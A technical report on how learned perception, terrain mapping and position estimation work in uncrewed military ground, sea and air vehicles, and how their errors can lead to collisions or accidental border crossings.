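# Machine-learning perception in autonomous military vehicles and the accidents it could cause

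## What perception does in a self-driving military vehicle

An uncrewed vehicle is a ground vehicle, boat, submarine or aircraft with nobody aboard. People control some of them by radio. Others drive themselves for part or all of a journey, and to do this they need software that turns data from cameras, laser scanners and radar into a description of the surroundings, such as where there are walls, people or soft ground. This task is called perception. Much of it is now done by learned perception, which is software that engineers train on large numbers of example images and scans instead of writing its rules by hand. When that software is wrong, the vehicle may hit something or someone, or stray into another state's territory.

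### The loop from sensor to wheel

The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, published *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* in 2002. The study's performance figures are out of date, but its division of the driving software into parts still describes a modern vehicle.

The loop starts with sensing. A camera records light and colour, and a laser scanner measures distances by timing the return of its own pulses. Perception turns these readings into what the Council called a world map, a stored description of the obstacles, ground and other vehicles nearby. To recognise objects, it may use an object detector, a trained model that marks them in an image or scan and gives each a class, such as "truck", and a confidence score. Meanwhile, localisation estimates the vehicle's own position and heading, usually by combining satellite navigation (GPS and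 similar systems) with motion sensors and a count of wheel turns. In planning, one module sets the destination, a second plans a route to it across a stored map, and a third picks the path from moment to moment. A final layer of software converts that path into motor commands. The loop repeats as the vehicle moves and new readings come in.

The planner can also send requests back to perception for a closer look at one patch of ground. Localisation may use landmarks that perception has recognised, so a misread landmark can shift the vehicle's estimate of where it is. The planner has little information to check the world map against. A missed detection, meaning a real object that the detector does not report, leaves the object off the map, and the planner may plot a path through it. A false alarm adds an obstacle that does not exist, and the vehicle may brake or swerve unnecessarily.

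Aircraft run the same loop but face different hazards. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, lists identifying images, avoiding other drones and locking on to a target among the tasks of machine learning in drone swarms. The first two serve both movement and attack, while locking on is a weapon function.

### Remote control, assistance and self-driving

Under remote control, a person watches the video and steers, so the operator does most of the perceiving. The Council's example was a small robot for searching buildings and tunnels, with very few navigation sensors and an operator less than about a kilometre away. With driver assistance, a person stays in charge and software does one narrow job, such as braking before an obstacle. In self-driving, software does all the perceiving and driving while a person supervises or only sets the destination.

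Real vehicles do not always fit into one of these categories. A supply vehicle may follow a trail of positions recorded by a vehicle ahead, which requires little perception as long as the gap is short and nothing has moved onto the path. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuum from remote control to full autonomy and notes that the same weapon may switch modes during use. After a crash, it therefore matters which mode the vehicle was in at the time, and this cannot be determined from its model name.

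Self-driving is also separate from automated firing. The *Uncrewed Aerial Ground And Maritime Systems Compendium* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses "autonomy" only for AI in navigation and object identification, and treats the automation of weapons separately. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that autonomy in Ukraine is partial and most advanced in the air, and that people keep a critical role in decisions to engage.

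### Written rules and learned ones

A programmer can write a rule such as "stop if the scanner finds anything taller than 30 centimetres in the path". Anyone who reads the rule can predict what the vehicle will do, including that it will stop for tall grass. But a programmer cannot list every way a person may look to a camera, such as crouching, lying flat, half behind a wall or in rain. The Council concluded in 2002 that urban driving was too complex for hand-built models and that the software would have to draw on data.

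Training solves that problem, but it produces a network of numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of rules. In *AI and International Security*, Puscas gives the example of an automatic emergency brake. Designers can define precisely what the whole braking system must do, but they struggle to write a formal specification for the recognition task inside it. A vehicle with a sound written rule for stopping can therefore still fail to stop, because the learned part did not recognize something it should stop for.

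Trained models are typically brittle, meaning that they perform well in familiar conditions and much worse outside them. Puscas gives the example of a model that has trained on thousands of pictures of ships but may still miss a ship in unusual weather. A model may also learn a chance correlation. If trees stood next to warehouses in the training data, a ground vehicle's navigation software may come to rely on that pairing. Engineers call a difference between training data and conditions of use "domain shift". Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a less obvious cause of the same failure, in which developers repeatedly tune a model on one test region and so make it worse elsewhere, even in kinds of terrain that the original training data covered.

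### Why armed forces want it anyway

Remote control depends on a radio link, which opponents can jam. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from CNAS, another Washington research institute, predicts that the United States and China would target each other's communications in a war, leaving uncrewed vehicles without some autonomy of little use. A commentary in the defence magazine War on the Rocks similarly concludes from the war in Ukraine that a machine needs enough onboard software to operate alone where neither the data link nor GPS is reliable.

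The other motives are to protect soldiers and to need fewer of them. An empty vehicle puts no crew at risk, and CSIS describes reducing soldiers' direct involvement in combat as the purpose of Ukraine's programme. Remote control moves the crew out of the vehicle, but each vehicle still needs an operator. The National Research Council expected soldiers to keep controlling ground vehicles for the foreseeable future and saw reducing the number of soldiers per vehicle as the goal. War on the Rocks also gives a shortage of operators as a reason for autonomy.

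CNAS notes that autonomous navigation might also improve safety by reducing human error, the most common cause of collisions at sea. A fair comparison therefore sets a self-driving vessel against a tired watch-keeper or a remote operator with a poor video feed.

### What a city street has and a battlefield lacks

Commercial self-driving cars work in surroundings built for driving, and can use high-definition maps and large stores of data on roads, signs and buildings. GE's *Rough Rider*, a contractor's account of its own army research project, says that military vehicles often have none of this, and sometimes no road. However, army mission profiles that the Council reviewed put 70 to 85 per cent of planned movement on primary or secondary roads. In combat, even these roads may have bomb craters, heaps of masonry and other debris that no map shows.

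*Verti-Bench* (2025), a paper on testing off-road vehicles, describes how leaving the road makes every step of the loop harder. Vibration adds noise to the motion sensors, and irregular scenery makes position estimates from camera images less reliable. Perception has to judge material as well as shape, since a vehicle can push through grass but not through a rock of the same height. It uses both to estimate traversability, which is whether and how easily a vehicle can cross a patch of ground. Planning is also harder because a vehicle's pose on broken ground takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, instead of the two coordinates and a heading that are enough on a flat street. The planner also has to account for wheel slip and the risk of rolling over.

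Enemy soldiers hide themselves and their vehicles, which makes them harder to detect. The University of Michigan's *Enhancing Fault Tolerance and Resilience in Autonomous Ground Vehicles* project, begun in 2025 with the US Army, is based on the expectation that opponents will also attack vehicle perception by physical and digital means. Measures that protect a vehicle can also limit what it perceives. A low hull is harder to hit, but it lowers the sensors and shortens the distance at which they can pick out a ditch. Laser scanners and radar emit energy that an enemy can detect, so the Council foresaw missions on which a vehicle would use them only occasionally or not at all.

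Real war also supplies little orderly training data. Arthur Holland Michel argued in a 2021 report for UNIDIR that conflict obstructs data collection so badly that autonomous systems will fail in unforeseeable ways. Breaking Defense's *Industry Starts Work On Weapons That Can See; Autonomy Comes Next* described a small example from 2020, a promotional video for a drone in which the recognition software drew the same box round a tree as round a person walking a few feet away. One contractor quoted in the article asked whether developers should weight training data towards "the weird stuff", since war would almost certainly bring things nobody had seen before.

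The war in Ukraine has eased the shortage of training data for some purposes. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) reports that Ukraine trains publicly available models on its own classified material. This helps drones find tanks, but it probably helps a self-driving truck much less, because aerial footage shows little of how a ditch looks from bumper height.

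### Two kinds of accident

An accident is an unintended event that does harm or creates a serious risk of it. A collision is an unintended impact between the vehicle and a person, another vehicle, a structure or the terrain. A stray crossing is an unintended entry into another state's land, waters or airspace, which can do political damage even if it injures no one.

This report does not count three related kinds of event as accidents. The first is deliberate intrusion, where someone ordered the vehicle across a border. Intrusions can be hard to tell from accidents, because the government that sent the vehicle has a reason to blame a malfunction, while the neighbouring government has a reason to say the crossing was deliberate even when it wasn't. The second is sabotage. In March 2023, for example, a Russian military aircraft interfered with an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea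 and collided with it, and the drone crashed. CNAS cites this as an incident that rules for avoiding accidents would probably not have prevented. The third is a weapon hitting the wrong target. A bad detector may cause this too, but it is a targeting error, because the user meant the weapon to hit something.

Whether electronic interference counts as sabotage or as a cause of an accident depends on what the opponent intended. Sending false satellite signals to lure a particular drone over a border is sabotage. When a drone strays because of jamming across a whole front, it is better to call this an accident with jamming among its causes, since nobody intended that result.

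Suppose a self-driving supply truck approaches a friendly position at 40 km/h, about 11 metres a second. Two soldiers are asleep in a car under a camouflage net, which they hung to hide it from the enemy. The net breaks up the car's outline in the camera image, and the detector's score for "car" stays below the threshold for reporting. The laser scanner returns the scattered points typical of a bush, so the world map shows brush that the truck can push through, and the planner keeps the truck going straight. At 15 metres, a door comes into view and the detector reports a car. If the system needs half a second to react and the gravel allows a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the truck needs about 18 metres to stop, so it hits the car at just under 20 km/h.

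Puscas describes how a drone could stray across a border by accident. A surveillance drone works along a contested border and uses trained vision software to back up GPS in case of jamming or spoofing (false satellite signals). Over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and settlements, the vision software fails, and the drone flies into the neighbour's airspace at a time of high tension. The neighbour may take this for an attack and respond with force. Puscas does not specify how the software's failure leads to the crossing, but one possible case is a drone patrolling 4 kilometres inside its own border with GPS jammed. Fresh snow has changed the ground, and the software mistakes the lake below for a similar one in its stored images that lies 10 kilometres inside the border. To get back to its patrol line, the drone flies 6 kilometres towards the border, which takes it 2 kilometres across.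 A software boundary gives no warning, because the drone's estimated position is still 4 kilometres inside its own border.

### Finding the cause

Both stories would look the same from outside if perception had worked perfectly and something else had gone wrong.

| Where the fault lies | The truck hits the car | The drone crosses the border |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The detector scores the car too low | The software takes one lake for another |
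| Localisation | A position error puts the truck beside its cleared lane | Motion sensors drift while GPS is out |
| Planning | The map contains the car, but the path passes too close | The planned turn is too wide for the wind |
| Communications | A remote stop command arrives late | The link drops and a stored return route cuts across the border |
| Human operator | A supervisor dismisses a correct warning | Someone enters a wrong waypoint |

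An accident can have causes from more than one row. With the drone over the wrong lake, jamming cut off GPS before snow made the vision software fail. Puscas observes that operators may react late or wrongly when a system fails after a long run of good performance, and that mistakes in how people use a system can cause accidents even when it works as intended. A workable test of whether perception caused an accident is to ask if the accident would still have happened had perception been right. The drone accident would not have, but the one caused by the mistyped waypoint would have happened regardless of how well the vision software worked that day.

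To work out what caused an accident, investigators need the raw sensor readings, the detector's output, the position estimate and the commands that followed. American road regulators require companies to report crashes that happen while some form of autonomy is on. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) cites an analysis of those reports that sorted San Francisco's cases into four general crash modes, including missed detections. If a drone comes down across a border, its owner may have nothing to analyse, because the neighbouring country has any logs the drone did not transmit.

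## How object recognition and terrain reading are built into the vehicle

The vehicle runs a chain of programs, each working on the output of the one before, and investigators need the logs from this chain after a crash. One branch finds separate objects, such as people and trucks, and another assesses the ground. Both feed a cost map, a grid of the surroundings in which each cell has a number for how undesirable it would be to drive there. The planner then searches for a path across the grid with a low total. Errors can enter at every step, and later steps can correct only some of them.

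### From sensor readings to a list of objects

No single sensor works well enough in all conditions. A camera captures colour and fine detail but needs light, and one camera does not measure distance. Two cameras side by side (stereo vision) measure distance from the slight shift between their images, though with typical cameras this becomes unreliable beyond 10 or 12 metres. Thermal cameras work in the dark. Laser scanners measure distance well, but their points are farther apart at longer range, and dust or snow can reflect the pulses before they reach an object. Radar reaches farther and works in dust and rain, but its image is coarse.

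Sensor fusion combines these readings into one estimate. The software needs the position of each sensor and the time of each reading, because a vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second moves a metre in a tenth of a second. *Historical Perspective*, an appendix to the National Research Council's 2002 study, describes how Demo II, an American programme of the 1990s, did this. Its obstacle software stamped every range reading with the time, then used the vehicle's position and tilt at that moment to place the reading on the map.

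The object detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1. Where several boxes overlap, a clean-up step keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the others, so two soldiers standing close together may end up sharing one box. The software then discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold the developers choose.

A tracker links the remaining boxes from one frame to the next. It predicts where each object should appear, matches new detections to the predictions and works out the object's speed. Most trackers report a new object only after several matches, and keep an existing one for a few frames if the detector loses it. This removes brief errors but delays reports of new objects. At ten frames a second, waiting for the third matching frame adds 0.2 seconds, or 2 metres of travel at 10 metres a second. A tracker cannot recover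 an object that never scores above the threshold, such as the car under the camouflage net.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.6 finds 80 of 100 people along a test route and raises one false alarm every 10 kilometres. Lowering the threshold to 0.3, without changing the network, might let it find 95 of them but raise a false alarm every 500 metres. The National Research Council described this trade-off in 2002, when detectors that found most pedestrians also reported many that were not there.

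The best threshold for stopping depends on how harmful each error is. Let p be the probability that the object is a person, M the harm of hitting someone and F the harm of a needless stop. Driving on has an expected harm of p × M, and stopping has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. Stopping is better when p is greater than F / (F + M). On a quiet road, where hitting a person may be a thousand times worse than a needless stop, the vehicle should stop when p is above about 0.001.

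A needless stop under fire can be deadly, because a truck halted in an open street is an easier target and may block the vehicles behind it. If a commander judges that hitting a person is only nine times worse than a needless stop, the threshold rises to 0.1, and the truck will sometimes drive on when a person is in the way. An enemy can also exploit a low threshold by putting a dummy in the road to stop the truck. The formula assumes that the detector's score is a true probability, but it often isn't, especially in conditions the training data did not cover.

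Designers can reduce the trade-off by making the vehicle respond less strongly to less certain detections, so that a doubtful one only slows it. They can also improve the model, which may reduce both kinds of error.

### From terrain to a cost map

Off the road, much of what can stop a vehicle is part of the terrain itself. Terrain segmentation classifies every pixel or map cell as, for example, gravel, mud, tall grass or water. Other software measures the terrain's shape, including slope, roughness and step height.

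Early systems relied on shape alone. In 1987 the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled test vehicle from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, made the first cross-country drive guided by its own sensors. Dense bushes returned a cloud of laser points, so a test based only on shape could classify them as obstacles even where the vehicle could push through. *Historical Perspective* traces the idea of traversability to this kind of problem and to steep slopes, which could be unsafe even with nothing in the way.

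Ditches cause the opposite error because they are easy to miss. For a sensor mounted 2 metres above the ground, a rock one metre high fills almost 3 degrees of the view at 20 metres, while a ditch one metre wide fills about a quarter of a degree. At 40 metres, the ditch fills less than a tenth of a degree. The National Research Council reported that the software of 2002 could detect standing water but not estimate its depth.

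A current example of the whole terrain branch comes from Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, who built it for a full-size all-terrain vehicle with funding from DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation. Laser scans and camera images fill a three-dimensional map 100 metres square and 20 metres high, centred on the vehicle. A network flattens this into a view from above and predicts two numbers for each cell, a cost C and a maximum safe speed S. The planner then scores each candidate path:

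path score = sum of C over the path + a huge penalty wherever speed exceeds S + K × distance from the path's end to the goal

The constant K sets how much rough ground the vehicle will accept to make progress. Suppose K is 0.5 per metre. A straight path crosses ten cells of tall grass, each with a penalty of 0.3, and ends 5 metres from the goal, so it scores 5.5. A detour along a trail crosses sixteen cells with a penalty of 0.05 each and ends 8 metres from the goal, so it scores 4.8. The planner takes the detour because its score is lower. If the network had given the grass a penalty of 0.1, the straight path would have scored 3.5 and won. If there is a ditch in the grass, an error of 0.2 per cell is enough to send the vehicle into it, even though the planner has worked correctly.

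### Adding up repeated readings

Many vehicles also keep an occupancy grid, in which each cell holds the probability that something solid fills it. The software updates this probability with every reading. To make the sum simple, it stores the log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero for a cell with an even chance of being occupied. If a new reading on its own would put the probability at r, the update is:

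new L = old L + ln(r / (1 − r))

If a cell starts at log-odds of zero and receives three readings of 0.7, each reading adds ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The total is 2.54, which converts to a probability of about 0.93.

Summing the readings is only correct if they are independent. Suppose a patch of shadow looks like a rock, and the same texture fools the detector in all three frames. The second and third readings then add no information, so the correct probability is still 0.7. If the three readings together carry as much information as one and a half independent ones, it is 0.78. A vehicle that brakes at 0.9 would brake for the shadow if it summed the readings as though they were independent, but not at either corrected probability. Wrongly assuming independence can also hide a real obstacle. If a log matches the colour of the track and gets three readings of 0.3, the sum lowers its probability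 to 0.07, and the planner treats the track as clear.

Engineers can cap the log-odds, count a new reading only after the vehicle has moved enough to change the view, or wait for a different type of sensor to agree. All of these slow the vehicle's response to real obstacles, except that waiting for a second sensor adds no delay when it detects the obstacle as early as the first.

### How far ahead the vehicle must see

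The distance a vehicle needs to stop is:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At 10 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 15 metres to stop, 5 before it brakes and 10 while braking. On wet grass it might decelerate only half as fast and need 25 metres. If the tracker and the occupancy grid need another half second to confirm the obstacle, the total rises to 30 metres. At 20 metres a second, with the same delays and grip, the vehicle needs 100 metres. The stopping distance starts when the software reports the obstacle, and by then the obstacle may be much closer than the sensor's maximum range.

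A vehicle that can see only as far as its stopping distance will often have to brake for an obstacle it could have steered around, or drive into a dead end. *Learning-on-the-Drive*, a paper on adapting terrain models during a drive, says vehicles travelling faster than 10 metres a second need to see more than 50 metres ahead, and describes laser data as noisy beyond 30 metres. Cameras see much farther, but people or an automated process must train the software to judge the distant ground in the images.

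### Stanley and the desert race

DARPA's Grand Challenge was a race for driverless vehicles through the Mojave Desert. In 2004 no entrant got past 5 per cent of the course. In 2005 five vehicles finished. Stanley, Stanford University's converted Volkswagen Touareg, was the fastest, finishing in just under seven hours. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) give an unusually full account of its perception in *Stanley*.

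Five laser scanners on the roof measured the ground ahead. The software marked a grid cell as an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than a set limit, for example 15 centimetres. At first, this rule produced many false alarms because the lasers measured ground up to 30 metres away, where an error of half a degree in the vehicle's estimated tilt moves a point up or down by about 26 centimetres. In the team's test data, the software marked 12.6 per cent of the ground known to be drivable as an obstacle, and some of these false obstacles were large enough to force the vehicle off the road.

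Thrun and colleagues noticed that the height errors grew with the time between the two scans, so they replaced the fixed rule with a probability test that allowed for larger errors when more time had passed. To tune the test, they had a person drive only over clear ground. The software labelled the strip under the car as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacle. Many of the side labels were wrong, since most of the desert beside the road was flat, but they were good enough for tuning. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground marked as obstacle fell to 0.002 per cent.

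The share of the side strips marked as obstacle fell only slightly, from 22.6 to 22.0 per cent. This suggests that the tuning reduced false alarms without causing many more missed detections, whereas a higher height limit might have caused them. This evidence is weak, though, because nobody had recorded which cells in the side strips held real obstacles.

The lasers could find obstacles out to about 22 metres. The team considered that enough for driving at 25 miles an hour but expected to need 35. A camera supplied the extra range. During the drive, the software took a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead that the lasers had found to be clear, located it in the camera image and learned its colours. It then looked for those colours farther away, often out to 70 metres. When the car moved from pavement to grass, the colour model adapted in less than a second.

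Colour is an unreliable guide, though, and the camera software treated grass as undrivable until Stanley was on it. The team therefore let the camera control only the speed, so that a false alarm from it would slow the car but could not steer it off the road, as one from the lasers could. If the camera found no clear corridor within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 miles an hour and relied on its lasers.

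These distances closely match the stopping formula. With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 3.8 metres per second squared, a car needs 22 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour and 40 metres from 35.

### LAGR and labels without annotators

Labelling off-road training data by hand is slow work, because a person has to outline every patch of mud and brush in thousands of images. Stanley used its lasers to label its camera images automatically. DARPA's Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) programme, which ran from 2004 to 2008, developed the same idea for robots without lasers. Each team received identical robots about the size of a shopping trolley, with two pairs of stereo cameras, and sent its software to a government group that tested it on courses the team had never seen.

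*Online Learning for Offroad Robots* (Hadsell, Sermanet and colleagues, 2007) describes a robot that used stereo vision within 12 metres to train a classifier that could identify obstacles up to 30 or 40 metres away. The robot stored its view of each distant spot and the spot's position. Once it was close enough for stereo vision to show whether the spot was clear, the software labelled the stored view accordingly. The classifier therefore learned what obstacles look like from far away as well as nearby. Before training, the software also resized parts of the image so that a tree appeared the same size at any distance.

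A classifier with settings from earlier drives disagreed with the stereo labels in 32 per cent of cases. Continued learning during the drive reduced this to 15 per cent. Hadsell and colleagues measured error against the stereo labels themselves, so these figures exclude any mistakes in the stereo vision. *Learning long-range vision for autonomous off-road driving* (Hadsell, Ben and colleagues, 2009) reported a range of more than 100 metres by the end of the programme.

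A label of this kind carries over the errors of the sensor that produced it. If stereo vision mistakes the surface of a pond for flat ground, the classifier learns to label water as safe, including water in the distance. When the software combines the stereo and classifier results, it counts the same error twice.

### What vehicles now learn from their own driving

More recent methods also use the jolts that motion sensors record as the vehicle drives. The software matches each jolt to the camera's earlier view of that place and uses it to label the view. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) lists flat surfaces, wheel grip and past driving among the usual sources of labels, and sound and motion data among the sources for a finer scale of difficulty. A vehicle cannot learn much about cliffs or deep water from jolts, because it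 has to drive over something to get the label.

The simplest training label is the path a vehicle has already driven. *FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using that path to label safe ground, training a model on each, and trained a fourth model on labels made by people. The first method marked only the strip the wheels would cover in the next two seconds. The second used a segmentation model to extend the label to the whole surface that strip lay on, such as the full width of a dirt road, and the third extended it using groups of similar-looking image patches. All four models then drove a small robot, a Clearpath Husky, over the same route on the same day.

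| Source of labels | Share of route driven autonomously | Times the operator took over |
|---|---|---|
| Driven path, extended by segmentation | 99.0% | 3 |
| Driven path, extended by similar patches | 97.7% | 3 |
| Human annotators | 96.3% | 7 |
| Driven path only | 87.5% | 8 |

The model trained on human labels had scored best on a public set of annotated images, but two of the automatic methods beat it on the robot. The test covered only one route on one day, which is too little to show which kind of label is better, but it does show that a ranking on stored images may not hold when the software is steering.

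Bonilla and colleagues also warn that labels depend on the abilities of the vehicle that collected the data. If that vehicle can crush brush, brush will be labeled as safe, and a smaller vehicle trained on those labels may get stuck. Their own experiment carries this risk because the training data came from an all-terrain vehicle much more capable than the Husky. An army that pools data from tanks and light trucks would have the same problem.

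One remedy is to make the cost depend on more than location. *DGT-Map* (2026) predicts a cost from position, direction of travel and vehicle, so a bank can have a low cost for driving down and a high cost for climbing. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) adds speed as a factor. A map that ignores speed may give a bumpy road a low cost without indicating that the vehicle should slow down.

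Triest and colleagues combine several of these methods to train a system on about four hours of expert driving, without human annotation. During training, the software finds the best path on its current cost map, then lowers costs where the expert drove and raises them where only its own path went. The network also learns to fill in ground that its sensors have not yet covered, using a map completed with readings from later in the drive. This helps it judge what lies behind a bush, but the filled-in part is a prediction, and the map will omit a hole there if nothing nearby indicates one.

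The network predicts a range of possible penalties for crossing each cell, and the planner can use the average of the worst ones instead of the overall average. In a snowy 1.4-kilometre trial, the standard version, which used the overall average, set the penalty for traffic cones too low and planned a path through them. Cones had not appeared in the training data. The cautious version, which used the worst penalties, drove round them. It had no collisions and averaged 4.49 metres a second, while the standard version had two collisions and averaged 4.79. These collision counts are very small, but they show how a designer can trade speed for safety without retraining the network.

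The level of caution also changed during the drive, rising when the vehicle was going fast and falling when it was making little progress. Lower caution helps a vehicle get out of a dead end, but it also means that a vehicle stopped in front of an unfamiliar obstacle, possibly a person lying in the grass, will gradually accept more risk.

### Single networks and simulated training

Some designs replace the whole chain with one network that turns sensor readings into steering, which engineers call end-to-end learning. ALVINN, a network built at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990, learned to steer from examples of a person driving. It worked on many roads, but *Historical Perspective* reports that a network trained on a road with tall grass on both sides had trouble after the grass was cut and turned brown. LeCun, Muller and colleagues later trained a small off-road robot in a similar way,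 using raw images and a human driver's steering angles, as described in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*.

*MAMMOTH* (Kotian, Subramanyan and Sundaram, 2026) describes a network that takes in colour images, thermal images, laser points and the vehicle's speed. It outputs eight short paths and predicts how bumpy each would be, which it learned from vertical jolts in about nine hours of recorded driving. The vehicle then takes one of the smoother paths. During training, the software randomly switches off some of the sensors so that the network learns to drive with the rest. This could be useful in a war, where mud may cover a camera or a fragment may break it. The network produces a new plan only twice a second, which is enough for the test robot's speed of 0.8 metres a second. At 10 metres a second, a vehicle would travel 5 metres between plans.

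Combining mapping and planning in a single network makes an accident harder to explain. If the system has a cost map, an investigator can check whether a rock the vehicle hit was on it. With a single network, the investigator may have only the sensor data and the chosen path. Triest and colleagues say safety-critical systems usually keep mapping and planning separate partly because this makes them easier to inspect and makes safety limits easier to add.

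Both kinds of system need examples of rare and dangerous events, which developers can produce in simulation. A simulator can place a burning truck across a road in any light, and it supplies perfect labels because it created every object in the scene. Kohl and Winer (2025), in *Training and Evaluating Machine Learning Models using XR Simulated Data*, trained three networks to set steering and throttle from virtual camera images. They wanted to take drivers out of convoys exposed to roadside bombs. They varied the brightness, noise and shadows in the images so that the networks would rely less on a scene looking one particular way.

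Kohl and Winer's networks drove on simulated highways and intersections, so the results do not show how they would perform on real roads. Simulated mud may look right but give the wrong grip, and simulators rarely model dust on a camera lens. Moving from simulation to the field is therefore itself a domain shift. DARPA's RACER programme for fast off-road driving has tested learned perception on real terrain.

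### At sea, in the air and under water

A boat has more room than a truck, but it has no brakes and takes longer to stop or turn. Its main long-range sensor is radar, which picks up a large steel ship many kilometres away. Waves reflect radar too, and a filter that removes their echoes may also remove the echo of a small wooden or rubber boat. Larger merchant ships broadcast their identity, position and course with Automatic Identification System transponders, but many small craft carry no transponder, warships can turn theirs off, and a sender can transmit a false position.

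Cameras have to find the vessels that radar and transponders miss, and a small unlit boat at night may be visible only to a thermal camera. Waves can hide the boat for several seconds, which can cause the tracker to drop it. Waves also tilt the camera, which makes range harder to estimate. Software can estimate a boat's range from how far below the horizon it appears. From a camera 3 metres above the water, a boat 300 metres away appears about 0.57 degrees below the horizon. If the software misjudges the camera's tilt by 0.3 degrees, it will estimate the range as about 200 or 630 metres, depending on the direction of the error. The software also has to recognise the type of vessel, because the collision rules at sea treat sailing boats, trawlers with their nets out and motor vessels differently. An autonomous boat that misclassifies another vessel may hold its course when it should give way.

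Aircraft meet fewer obstacles than ground vehicles do, but the obstacles are often small and approach quickly. Two drones flying towards each other at 20 metres a second cover the last 100 metres between them in 2.5 seconds. At that distance, a drone 30 centimetres across is five or six pixels wide in a camera image that is 1,920 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees. A power line one centimetre thick is less than a fifth of a pixel wide at the same distance, and laser pulses can pass on either side of it. Software may do better to look for pylons and assume there are wires between them. A multi-rotor drone can stop in the air, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to turn away. At 25 metres a second and a bank of 45 degrees, it needs about 64 metres to turn, plus the distance it covers while the software reacts.

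Under water, light fades within metres or tens of metres and radar does not work, so vehicles rely on sonar, which sends out sound and times the echo. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres a second in water, so an echo from an object 150 metres away takes 0.2 seconds to return. Layers of different temperature bend the sound, and reflections from the surface and the seabed can make objects appear on sonar that do not exist. Fishing nets and mooring lines return little sound and can trap a vehicle. Labelled sonar images are much scarcer than photographs, so there is less data to train a detector. Moving slowly partly compensates for these problems, since a vehicle travelling at 2 metres a second has more than a minute to respond to something 150 metres away. But sonar pulses, like laser and radar on land, can reveal the vehicle's position.

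## How the vehicle estimates its position and how it can cross a border by mistake

The cost map covers only the ground near the vehicle. To follow a long route or stay on its own side of a border, a vehicle also needs its latitude and longitude. Satellite navigation and software that matches camera images to a stored map both supply these directly. Motion sensors and counts of wheel rotations measure only how far and in which direction the vehicle has moved since its last known position. Navigators call estimating position from these measurements dead reckoning, and its errors accumulate.

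A program called a filter combines these sources to estimate the vehicle's position and how far off that estimate may be. This uncertainty grows as the vehicle moves and shrinks when a new position fix arrives.

### Satellite navigation, jamming and spoofing

A satellite-navigation receiver times radio signals from several satellites. For each one:

measured distance = true distance to the satellite + speed of light × error of the receiver's clock

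A satellite navigation receiver needs signals from at least four satellites to work out its three coordinates and its clock error. In the open, the position is usually right to within a few metres. The error does not grow with distance travelled, because the receiver calculates each position afresh. Buildings and steep valleys increase the error by blocking or reflecting the signals.

Satellite navigation is very sensitive to interference because its signals are very weak when they reach the ground and the public ones are unprotected, according to the survey *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025). Jamming drowns out the signals with noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver loses the satellites one after another and stops producing a position. The software can detect this loss and switch to dead reckoning, so the danger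 depends on how long the vehicle must then travel without a fix. Estonia's defence minister said jamming was why a drone, most likely Ukrainian, entered Estonian airspace in May 2026, the American radio station WTOP reported.

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes how a spoofed receiver locks on to counterfeit signals and reports a false position. The receiver appears to work normally. Civilian signals carry nothing that proves who sent them. If the false position is 1 km north of the true one, the autopilot steers south to return to its route and ends up 1 km south of it.

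A sudden jump of a kilometre in the satellite position is easy to notice, but *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) deals with false positions that move away from the true one so slowly that checks for jumps miss them. A vehicle can compare the satellite position with its own motion sensors, but those have errors too. At 20 metres a second, a vehicle whose motion sensors have a 1 per cent error cannot distinguish that error from a false position that drifts by 0.2 metres a second, or 720 metres in an hour.

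Comparing positions with other drones may not reveal spoofing either. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) examines an attack that gives every drone in a group the same slowly growing offset. The distances between the drones still match their reported positions, so the drones cannot detect the error by checking against each other. A drone needs an independent source of absolute position, such as map matching, to detect the shift.

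### Inertial sensors and odometry

An inertial unit contains accelerometers, which measure changes of speed, and gyroscopes, which measure turning. Software adds up the accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get distance. Over short periods, a constant accelerometer error b therefore causes a position error that grows with the square of the time t:

position error = ½ × b × t²

A constant accelerometer error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. An error of a hundredth of a degree in the estimated tilt of the inertial unit causes a larger position error, because the software then counts 0.0017 metres per second squared of gravity as forward acceleration. When a ground vehicle stops, the software can cancel the accumulated speed error, but only an outside fix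 can correct the position.

Wheel odometry estimates distance by multiplying the number of wheel turns by the tyre's circumference. If wear has made the tyre 1 per cent smaller, the software overstates every distance by about 1 per cent. The estimate is also too high when the wheels spin in mud, and too low when they lock and slide. These errors grow with the distance travelled, so they do not increase while the vehicle is parked.

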